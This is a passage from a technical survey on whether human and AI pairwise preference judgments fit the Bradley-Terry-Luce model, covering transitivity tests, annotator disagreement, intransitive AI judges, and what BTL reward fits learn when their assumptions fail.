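Si uses three patterns to show how the explanations differ. In the table, "difficulty alone" means that everyone has the same transitive preferences, but some pairs are harder to compare than others. "Disagreement alone" means that people have different scales, but each person finds all pairs equally hard to compare.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Triangle sum | Difficulty alone | Disagreement alone |
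|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 2.2 | Possible | Impossible |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.0 | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 2.2 | Impossible | Impossible |

People who all rank A above B above C could still choose A over B and B over C with probability 0.9, but A over C with probability only 0.6, if they find A and C hard to compare. If the log odds equal the difference in value divided by the difficulty of the comparison, comparing A with C must be more than five times as hard as the other two comparisons combined. Difficulty therefore can't behave like a distance here, because it violates the triangle inequality.

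If A is preferred to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 1/3, the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single transitive ranking fits them, however hard the comparisons are. Condorcet's three equal groups produce exactly these probabilities.

The last pattern needs both explanations. It is a majority cycle, which rules out a shared ranking, and its sum of 2.2 is too high for disagreement alone. Si builds it from two equally common types:

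- One type ranks C, A, B. They choose C over A and A over B 90 percent of the time, but C over B only 60 percent.
- The other type ranks B, C, A. They choose B over C and C over A 90 percent of the time, but B over A only 60 percent.

Each type finds one pair unusually hard to compare. Averaging their choices gives 65 percent for A over B, 65 percent for B over C and 10 percent for A over C.

All of these explanations assume that every person's preferences are transitive. A person with cyclic preferences could also produce either of the two majority cycles in the table. Pooled choices rule out transitive preferences for everyone only when the triangle sum is above 2 or below 1. For example, if people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.9 each, the sum is 2.7. This conclusion also requires that people's preferences don't depend on which question comes up.

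### Snacks and distorted images

Si first applied the method to an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018, in which 31 people chose once between each pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 percent of the time. If everyone shared a single scale, they should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84 percent of the time.

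Comparison difficulty could explain this, because two chocolate snacks may be easier to compare with each other than with a fruit snack. Disagreement could also explain it, since the triangle sum is 1.81, well within the limits. If about 40 percent of people like Fruit Snacks best and most of the others like KitKat best, the three percentages follow without anyone making an error.

The other experiment, by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, was about perception. Participants saw a reference image and two versions of it, and said which version was more similar to the reference. Each of the 40 reference images had 15 distorted versions. Including the undistorted version, this made 4,800 pairs, and each pair received 40 responses. Prashnani and colleagues had modelled the responses with BTL, giving each version one similarity score.

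Si checked every set of three, four and five options in both datasets. The table shows the percentage of sets that each explanation fails to fit. The last two rows show how often each explanation would fail if the choice probabilities were random numbers.

| Data | Options in the set | One scale for everyone | Difficulty alone | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 3 | 41.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
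| Snacks | 5 | 99.0 | 26.4 | 0 |
| Images | 3 | 29.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Images | 5 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Random numbers | 3 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Random numbers | 5 | 99.998 | 88.3 | 95.2 |

Disagreement fits both experiments better than difficulty does, although it is the stricter explanation and rules out more of the random data. Si concludes that disagreement better explains why a single scale fails.

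Chance may explain some of these failures, because the percentages come from simple counts that don't adjust for sampling error. In one snack triple, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 choices to 13. This counts as a majority cycle, but people with no preference would often produce splits that uneven. KitKat's results of 26 out of 31 against M&M's and 19 out of 31 against Fruit Snacks differ by roughly two standard errors, a gap that chance could produce in some of the 680 triples.

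Si tests statistically whether disagreement alone can explain the observed frequencies. The test measures how far they lie outside the hull and compares this distance with what sampling error would produce. For the images, Si used half of the responses to find sets outside the hull and the other half to test them. At the 5 percent level, the test rejected this explanation for 1 set of three images, 13 sets of four and 66 sets of five. Some of these rejections are probably due to chance.

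The test can miss small violations. In Si's simulations with three options, 100 people answered ten questions each. The test detected the violation 76 percent of the time when the true triangle sum was 2.12, just above the limit of 2, but only 15 percent of the time when the sum was 2.03. With 500 people, the detection rate at 2.03 rose to 37 percent.

### Why a good fit doesn't establish the cause

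The snack data were likely to be consistent with disagreement alone, even if some people's answers were cyclic. Each person answered all three questions in a triple once, so the triangle sum is the average number of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" that a person's answers make true. Cyclic answers make all three true or none, so they push the sum above 2 only if they are common and mostly go in the same direction. Suppose 10 of the 31 people made all three statements true, 11 made two true and 10 made one true. The sum would be (30 + 22 + 10)/31 = 2, so disagreement alone could still explain the answers.

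Another task in Clithero's experiment gives more direct evidence. The same 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Twenty-six of them never changed their answer about Fruit Snacks or about M&M's. Of these, nine always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences. Si's test rejected the hypothesis that everyone prefers the same snacks to the bar (p < 0.001).

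So these people really disagreed, and many were very consistent. This makes disagreement a plausible explanation for the snack results, but comparison difficulty may also have had an effect. The task can't reveal cycles because it compares every snack with the same bar. For the images, a similar check isn't possible because the public data don't identify who gave each response.

Collective rationalizability also doesn't require the types to be different people. Jim's adviser would satisfy it by herself, because her ranking changes from day to day. A constant bias, such as one towards long answers, still fits a single scale, so users with different biases would look like users with different tastes.

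### Rankings of three or more options

Even if disagreement is the right explanation, pooled pairwise choices may not reveal what the groups are. Both populations in this table would produce Clithero's results for the three snacks. The first is Si's, converted from percentages to people.

| Ranking, best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 18 | 13 |
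| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 | 12 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 | 0 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 1 | 1 |
| M&M's, KitKat, Fruit Snacks | 0 | 5 |

In both populations, 26 people prefer KitKat to M&M's, 18 prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks and 19 prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks. But M&M's are nobody's favourite in the first population and five people's favourite in the second, so a shop that stopped selling them would disappoint people only in the second. More pairwise choices wouldn't distinguish the populations, but asking each person to rank all three snacks would.

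Raheja and Pochhi's survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), states as a general result that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram and colleagues use this point to argue for collecting richer feedback, but the survey wrongly credits their paper to Qin and colleagues.

The result is too strong when stated this generally, since exact pooled probabilities for five options nearly always determine a mixture of two BTL types. This is largely because the BTL assumption rules out most of the other populations that would give the same probabilities. A developer who doesn't want to assume a particular form for each type's preferences needs richer data.

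A person who ranks three outputs can't express a cycle, because every ranking is transitive, so rankings can't reveal this kind of irrationality. To look for cycles, a developer has to ask the same person about each of the three pairs separately and keep that person's answers together.

### Repeated choices by the same person

Repeating a question helps to separate stable preferences from noise. Suppose a group splits evenly between two answers. If each person has a fixed preference, everyone will choose the same answer when asked again. If nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random, only about half will. Repeating all three comparisons that make up a cycle also helps to show whether the cycle was a random error, as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model.

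*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) analyses a similar ambiguity. Annotators who must pick one of two outputs may have no strict preference, but their choice is recorded as one. The paper argues that anonymous pairwise choices can't separate these forced answers from real differences between people, and that a better estimator wouldn't help. It also doesn't treat every lasting difference between annotators as a legitimate difference in values. An annotator who always picks the left output when unsure will repeat the answer if the layout stays the same, so an experimenter who repeats a question should also swap the order.

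How often a developer has to repeat a question depends on what the answers are for. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) consider ranking AI models by their average utility to users. They assume that each user follows BTL on each task, but that users can differ in any way. One answer per user isn't enough to determine the ranking, even with unlimited users. Suppose 80 percent of users slightly prefer model X to model Y, with log odds of 0.5, and 20 percent strongly prefer Y, with log odds of 2.5. The average log odds in favor of X are 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = −0.1, so Y has the higher average utility. But users in the large group choose X 62 percent of the time and users in the small group choose it 8 percent of the time, so X wins 51 percent of the pooled choices.

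Repeated answers reveal how strongly each user prefers one model. If p is the probability that a user chooses X, the log odds equal the infinite sum

(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The user chooses X twice in a row with probability p², three times in a row with probability p³, and so on. With d answers from each user, a developer can estimate the first d terms without knowing p. In the example, the average over users still favours X after five terms but correctly favours Y after seven.

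The omitted terms shrink exponentially as d grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. A more obvious method is to estimate each user's utility difference within its known limits and average the estimates, but this can need four times as many repeats when the gap halves. It cuts off estimates above the limit but keeps those that are too low, which biases the average.

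No method can do better than the logarithm. With one answer per user, we can learn only the average of p. With two, we can also learn the average of p², and each further answer adds the average of the next power of p. Two populations can have the same averages for all of these powers and still favour different models, although the possible difference shrinks quickly as the number of answers per user grows.

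Most users don't have to answer that many times. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods stops asking each user after a random number of answers and gives more weight to the later ones, to make up for the users who stopped earlier. In simulations where the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.002, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per user per task. But some users had to answer the same question many more times.

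Existing datasets rarely contain repeated comparisons by the same person. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or about 2.7 votes each. Checking one person for a cycle takes at least three votes on the same three outputs, and asking each question twice takes six. The average user gave too few votes for either, and those votes were probably on different prompts.

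Aiyer and Shao's result assumes that every user follows BTL, so it isn't a test for irrationality either. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people may remember what they chose. Most of Clithero's participants gave the same answer ten times, which may mean that they had very strong preferences or that they decided once and then repeated their answer.

### Response times and known answers

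Response times can help when a developer can't repeat questions. People usually decide quickly when they have a clear preference, so an even split with quick answers suggests two groups with firm preferences. An even split with slow answers suggests that the options are close in value or hard to compare, though response times alone can't show which.

Researchers can measure difficulty more directly by asking questions with known answers. Si describes a 2023 study in which Enke and Shubatt asked people which of two lotteries had the higher average payout, rather than which they preferred. Tastes don't affect the correct answer, so if the gap in average payout is the same for two pairs of lotteries, the pair with the higher error rate is harder to compare. Researchers can then check whether people's preferences are also less consistent for the harder pairs. This method doesn't work for snacks,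 because there is no correct answer about which one a person should prefer.

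## What do human comparisons of AI outputs show?

People's votes on AI outputs depart from BTL by more than chance would explain, but in the most direct test the departure is small. Departures can be much larger when AI models are the judges, especially on moral questions. Researchers can rarely identify the causes, because most datasets don't show what else the same person chose or whether that person would make the same choice again.

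### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested BTL on 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. The options are language models, not single answers, so BTL gives each model one score. He excluded ties, which made up 31 percent of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Thirty-two scores have only 31 independent differences, so the 74 log odds could deviate from BTL in 43 independent ways.

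He then split the log odds into a score part and a cyclic part, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. The cyclic part, which he calls cyclic energy, made up 4.2 percent of the total sum of squares. Under BTL it is zero for exact probabilities, but sampling error can make it nonzero when the probabilities are estimated from votes. With about 200 votes per pair, the winning percentage of two evenly matched models has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and these errors don't cancel around a loop.

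Xing fitted BTL to the votes, then simulated new votes from the fitted model 2,000 times to see how much cyclic energy chance alone would produce, keeping each pair's number of votes unchanged. The cyclic part averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations and reached 4.2 percent in fewer than one in a hundred. One score per model therefore doesn't fully explain the votes.

A single score per model still predicts the votes well. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with using each pair's own winning percentage, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Part of that loss is sampling noise, and Xing roughly estimates the loss without it at 0.0013 bits. For two evenly matched models, this is equivalent to predicting 52 percent when the true figure is 50. The evidence for the error comes from all the pairs together, because an error this small is hard to see in any one pair,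 and no single loop of three models stood out from the many that Xing checked.

The result holds if the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, but it weakens if each tie counts as half a win for both models. The p-value then rises from 0.008 to 0.06, and the result is no longer significant when sparsely compared pairs are also included. Xing suggests that the ties dilute the pattern.

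Uneven attention could cause this cyclic part, but so could pooling comparisons from different prompts. Suppose the people who compared models A and B mostly asked about code, while those who compared B and C mostly asked for stories. The log odds of A over B and of B over C might then not sum to the log odds of A over C, even if everyone agreed about which answers were better. The test also doesn't show whether BTL holds for single answers, which are what a reward model scores. Testing that would require comparisons among at least three answers to the same prompt.

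### Moral choices by many people

Hidden groups may be easier to find when people choose between moral outcomes. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when it can't avoid a collision. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fitted a mixture model to the choices people made in cases with one potential victim on each side. These cases covered 50 kinds of pedestrian, who differed in traits such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally. The model allows up to five types of chooser, each of which follows BTL except that it makes some choices at random, with both options equally likely.

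The fitted model has three types. The largest accounts for 59 percent of the choices and spares children and pregnant women while sacrificing executives and criminals. The second, with 26 percent, spares law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third accounts for the remaining 15 percent. Chawla and colleagues summarize the shares as 2.57 effective components, a number that would be 3 if the three types were equally common and 1 if one type accounted for all the choices.

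The percentages are shares of choices, not of people. The fit doesn't use information about who made each choice, so it can't distinguish people who each hold one of three moral outlooks from people who each switch between them. Chawla and colleagues used only AI models' choices when they tested for a single ordering and when they checked the mixture's predictions on new pairs. The human result shows that three types can describe people's choices, but not that one type can't.

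### When two people judge the same pair

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured human consistency more directly. Its test, SAGE, doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each question comes with six AI answers, which form 15 pairs, and judges compare every pair twice, once in each order. The two verdicts conflict unless the judge picks the same answer both times or calls a tie both times.

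Twenty graduate students compared pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions, each with six answers. Their judgments conflicted on 14.5 percent of the pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2 percent when one model had written all six. Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent.

However, they always gave the two orders to different students, so that nobody could remember and repeat an answer. A conflict could therefore mean that the order mattered, that one student was unsure, or that the two students disagreed. If 79 percent of students always preferred one answer and 21 percent always preferred the other, two students picked at random would conflict 33 percent of the time, even though each was consistent.

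SAGE also counts the smallest number of a question's 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. For the harder questions, the students' average was 6.5. Conflicting pairs account for 5.0 of those changes, because they made up 33.2 percent of the 15 pairs and each needs at least one change. Only the other 1.5 reflect verdicts on different pairs that don't fit together. More than one student judged each question, so even these don't show that any student had cyclic preferences.

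### The same person asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) separates the two explanations by asking some participants twice. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with stored information about them and one without. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Repeated comparisons | Same answer preferred again |
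|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9 percent |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6 percent |
| All | 75 | 68.0 percent |

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, and a switch to this option counts as a disagreement. In the full study, they chose it in 18 percent of the judgments that passed quality checks. Someone who chose it equally often but otherwise answered at random would match an earlier preference only 41 percent of the time, and the participants did much better than that.

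The sample is small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 68 percent figure would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they used only strong ones.

This inconsistency is compatible with BTL, which predicts that people will sometimes change their minds about close pairs. Ignoring ties, we would see 68 percent agreement if people chose their favourite 80 percent of the time in every pair. We would also see it if they had a firm preference in 36 percent of the pairs and guessed in the rest, in which case most of the recorded choices wouldn't express a preference.

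### Answers without a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a serious problem for human feedback. They start from a finding that the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964. When people answered the same survey question months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

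Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. A constructed preference contains some information about what a person values, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. They propose four kinds of consistency check:

- **Over time:** does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
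- **Across wordings:** does the answer stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't?
- **Across orders:** does the answer depend on which option comes first?
- **Across items:** does the annotator take similar positions on different items that involve the same value?

An annotator can pass all four checks and not be measuring what the developer intended. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may be completely consistent. To detect this, developers would need to ask annotators how they understand the instructions, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

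Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to ratings of single items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where an annotator had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these, or 57 percent, as non-attitudes. One annotator rated the same reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57 percent does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. The classification also relies on their view of whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference.

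In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the same annotators rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of the prompts. If inconsistency were only random error, removing inconsistent annotators shouldn't change the average much. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, though. Consistent annotators may have different values, and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because there is little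 room for the scores to differ.

Pairwise choices can violate the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model if some of them are guesses, even when people's real preferences follow the model exactly. Pooling people who have a preference with people who don't can have the same effect.

### Intransitive AI judges

Developers often use AI models in place of annotators, because they can judge thousands of pairs cheaply. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where an AI judge preferred A to B and B to C, but didn't prefer A to C. They found such cases in 10.8 percent of UltraFeedback samples for Llama 3 8B, and in 7.6 percent for Llama 3 70B. These rates alone don't refute BTL, because independent choices that follow it can form cycles more often than this by chance.

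Tripathi and colleagues also had the judges rank three answers at a time, and replaced the third answer with another. The order of the first two reversed in 10.5 percent of samples for the smaller model and 7.1 percent for the larger one. When the answer they replaced came first in the list, these rates rose to 17.0 and 13.5 percent. Under Luce's axiom, the third answer shouldn't affect the odds between the other two, although chance could account for some of these reversals.

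Intransitive judges are a problem for leaderboards that compare every model with the same opponent. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then B ranks above A when C is the opponent, even though A beats B directly. Chawla and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, *Investigating non-transitivity in LLM-as-a-judge*, which found that rankings depend on the choice of opponent.

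Feng and colleagues ran SAGE on 13 AI judges, most of them current in 2025. The table compares three of these judges with the students on the harder questions. The last column is the total number of changes minus one for each conflicting pair.

| Judge | Pairs with conflicting verdicts | Changes needed for a ranking | Changes beyond one per conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 33.2 percent | 6.5 | 1.5 |
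| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 percent | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6 percent | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 percent | 8.9 | 0.3 |

The AI judges' main problem is that they contradict themselves on single pairs when the order changes. None of the 13 needed more than 0.9 extra changes. Each AI model judged every pair itself, while the students' verdicts came from several people who may have disagreed, so the students' higher figure doesn't show that they are less rational.

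### Do AI models have several rankings?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one score per item, plus noise of any shape, could explain AI models' choices. They asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, Moral Machine victims, American cities (by population) and radioactive isotopes (by half-life). Each task had 50 items. The models judged every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

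Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked each set of three items by Borda count and checked whether the top item beat the bottom one at least as often as it beat the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beat the bottom one. They averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three. To see how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, they fitted an increasing curve that turns a difference in Borda count into a probability, then simulated choices from it 1,000 times.

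Chawla and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that a single score explains the preferences for nearly all combinations of model and task. The violations remained when they looked at one order and one version of the instructions at a time, so pooling over orders and instructions doesn't explain the violations. Their size varied greatly. The table shows the average shortfall beyond chance for some of the combinations, along with the number of effective components in the fitted mixture.

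| Model and task | Shortfall beyond chance, in percentage points | Effective components |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, cities | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moral choices | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral choices | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B, cities | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, moral choices | 8.6 | 1.93 |

For all seven models, the shortfall was larger for moral choices than for cities. Even a shortfall of 0.02 points was statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a single score would mislead anyone.

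Chawla and colleagues conclude from violations of strong stochastic transitivity that no single ordering can explain the choices, but a model with one ranking could also produce such violations if some pairs were harder to compare than others. Some of the choices do form cycles, though. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete more often than a male executive, and the executive more often than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

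Their explanation is that an AI model contains several rankings, learned from people with different values, and that each answer draws on one of them. This is supported by the mixture's predictions for pairs left out of the fitting, which were at least as good as those of a single BTL ranking in most cases. But in eight of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture had only one component, even though the test had rejected a single score. Either something else explains the violations there, or the fitting procedure missed the other components.

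There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Four of the 29 fits failed the researchers' checks for a stable answer, though the fit to human data passed. Two of the 29 gave nearly five effective components, the most the model allows, and in simulations the method recovered five true components less reliably than smaller numbers. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from a single ranking whose errors are related across items.

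Disagreement between components can come from conflicting values in one task and from poor knowledge in another. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but in the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined share of 41 percent placed it third among the 50 cities, while the largest component placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues describe this as confusion about particular items.

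### Experiments that change one thing

Feng and colleagues suspected that an AI judge uses different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair, conflicting verdicts fell by 16 percent, and the number of changes needed to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11 percent. Shifting criteria therefore seem to explain part of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

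Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers in which an AI judge had already picked a winner, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judges then switched to the rewritten answer about 35 percent of the time. When they scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7, only about 9 percent of the preferences changed. BTL could account for the effect of tone if it added a fixed amount to an answer's score. But tone apparently counts for more when a judge compares two answers directly, so scores learned from comparisons may not match the ratings the judge gives the same answers separately.

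## What does a BTL fit learn when its assumptions fail?

The usual fitting procedure returns a score for every option even if people choose in cycles, misjudge the options or disagree with one another. The scores alone don't show whether BTL is true. If it is false, they no longer measure positions on a hidden scale, but they still have a definite meaning, which depends partly on how often people compare each pair.

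### Why the scores follow Borda counts

An option's Borda count is its average probability of being chosen over the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, no matter how people choose, a BTL fit ranks options by their Borda counts if all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the data are unlimited, and the fit can give each option any score.

The proof starts from a property of the fit, which is that each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. When all pairs come up equally often, this means that for any option A,

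sum of fitted P(A over X) = sum of actual P(A over X),

where both sums run over all the other options X. The right side is A's Borda count multiplied by the number of other options.

Suppose the fit gives A a higher score than B. A then has a higher fitted probability than B of beating any third option, and is also more likely to beat B than to lose to it. The left side is therefore larger for A than for B, so the right side must be too, and A has the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, options with equal scores have equal Borda counts. The argument still holds with a penalty on extreme scores, which adds a multiple of each option's score to its left side, because that term is also larger for A.

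When people disagree, Borda counts don't reflect how much each person cares. If everyone chooses without error, an option's Borda count is the share of the other options it beats in each person's ranking, averaged over everyone. Someone who badly needs an option counts no more than someone who slightly prefers it to everything else. This is why a chatbot trained on the choices of mostly well-off college applicants learns to leave out the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the developer instead asked people for numerical utilities and fitted those by least squares, the result would be each option's average utility.

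### A fit that reverses a majority

A BTL fit can put two options in the opposite order to the majority, even when the majority preferences form a ranking, as when most people choose A over B, B over C and A over C.

| Pair | Actual log odds | Actual probability | Fitted score difference | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 52.5 percent | −0.2 | 45.0 percent |
| B over C | 1.0 | 73.1 percent | 0.7 | 66.8 percent |
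| A over C | 0.2 | 55.0 percent | 0.5 | 62.2 percent |

The least-squares scores, the score part of the Hodge decomposition, are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.4 for C, so B comes first. The Borda counts give the same order, at 0.54 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.36 for C. A narrowly beats both B and C, but B ranks higher because its wide margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

Xing proved that when the log odds are small, the maximum-likelihood fit is close to these least-squares scores. Here, maximum likelihood gives 0.10, 0.28 and −0.39 if people compare every pair equally often. In Xing's own example, the log odds for the same three pairs are in the ratio 1 to 5 to 1, and the reversal persists even when they are as large as 0.4, 2 and 0.4.

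Uneven attention could produce the log odds in the table. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and attention is 1 when people compare B with C but only 0.1 for the other two pairs. Multiplying attention by the difference in value gives log odds of 0.1 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.2 for A over C. People then choose the better option more than half the time in every pair, but the fit still ranks B above A.

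A developer could easily miss this mistake because the fit predicts choices almost as well as the true probabilities do, with a loss about 0.015 bits per comparison higher.

### Why it matters which pairs people compare

Xing's result also covers data in which some pairs are compared more often than others. The fit then weights each pair's squared error by that pair's share of the comparisons. In the example, the log odds add up to 0.9 around the loop, but the fitted differences must add up to zero, so the errors must add up to 0.9. Most of that error falls on the pairs with the fewest comparisons.

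The next table shows the least-squares scores for the same preferences under five ways of collecting the data.

| Share of comparisons: A–B, B–C, A–C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 | B, A, C |
| 80, 10 and 10 percent | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.40 | A, B, C |
| 50, 50 and 0 percent | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.70 | A, B, C |
| 50, 0 and 50 percent | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | A, B, C |
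| 0, 50 and 50 percent | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | B, A, C |

In each of the last three rows, people never compare one of the pairs. The data then contain no loop, so BTL fits them perfectly, but the three fits give different rankings.

When developers collect feedback on AI outputs, the outputs usually come from the model they are about to train. If the model generates the two outputs in each pair independently, the proof of the Borda theorem still works, except that each opponent is weighted by how often the model produces it. In the example, the fit ranks B above A whenever C makes up more than about 12 percent of the model's outputs. If the model rarely produced C, the fit would rank A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

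One of the earliest objections of this kind also depends on uneven sampling. According to *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Noothigattu and colleagues showed in 2020 that maximum likelihood can contradict a consistent majority ranking, using an example in which some pairs were compared more often than others. A reward model may do worse if it can't assign each output an arbitrary score. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can contradict even a unanimous preference.

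### Majority winners and average welfare

Option A in the example is a Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Whether the fit is wrong to rank B first depends on why people chose as they did. If the cause is uneven attention, A is better and the fit is wrong. But people with different fixed rankings could produce the same choices, since the triangle sum, 0.525 + 0.731 + 0.450 ≈ 1.71, is within the limits of 1 and 2. If each of them gets 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third, the average is 1.07 points for A, 1.21 for B and 0.72 for C, so B is the best choice for the group as a whole.

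The fit can also fail to pick the option that is best by both average utility and majority preference. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 percent of people get a utility of 10 from option A and the rest get 0. For B, 90 percent get 3 and the rest get 1. Everyone gets 2 from C. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60 percent of people prefer it to each alternative. But its Borda count is 0.60, while B's is 0.65 because 90 percent of people prefer B to C. The fit therefore ranks B first.

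Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example with log odds of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2, suppose 14 percent of annotators rank A first, B second and C third. If they falsely say they prefer C to B, B's probability of beating C falls from 73 to 59 percent. B's Borda count then falls just below A's, so A, their favourite, comes first.

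Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a training method can lose when users disagree. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses between outputs according to BTL, so the log odds of preferring one output to another are β times the difference in utility. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any AI model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the average utility that was achievable.

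For example, let β be 5. Output X has utility 1 for 10 percent of users and 0 for the rest, while output Y has utility 0.05 for everyone. X's average utility is 0.10, twice that of Y. The users who value X choose it 99 percent of the time, and the others choose Y 56 percent of the time. Overall, X wins 49.3 percent of comparisons, so a reward model gives Y the higher score. The minority's preference is 19 times as strong as the majority's, but their probability of choosing X can't exceed 1.

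The loss grows as β rises, even though users with a high β choose more reliably. If everyone always picks the output they like better, their choices don't show whether they like it a little better or a lot. Some randomness helps because people make more errors when the difference is small.

Gölz and colleagues proved the following bounds for large β and unlimited data.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far training moves the AI model | Distortion with such a limit |
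|---|---|---|
| Training on a BTL reward model | At least about β, at most of order β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

Nash learning trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer to those of any rival model. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as a BTL reward model. If developers choose pairs in a way that makes one output depend on the other, the distortion of a BTL reward model has no upper bound for a given β.

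Part of the loss is therefore unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. At β = 5, every method has a distortion of at least 2.53 for some population. The additional loss from using a BTL reward model is more worrying, particularly in the last column, because developers nearly always limit how far training moves the model. But these figures are worst cases and don't measure how much average utility real users lose.

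### What if each pair has only one label?

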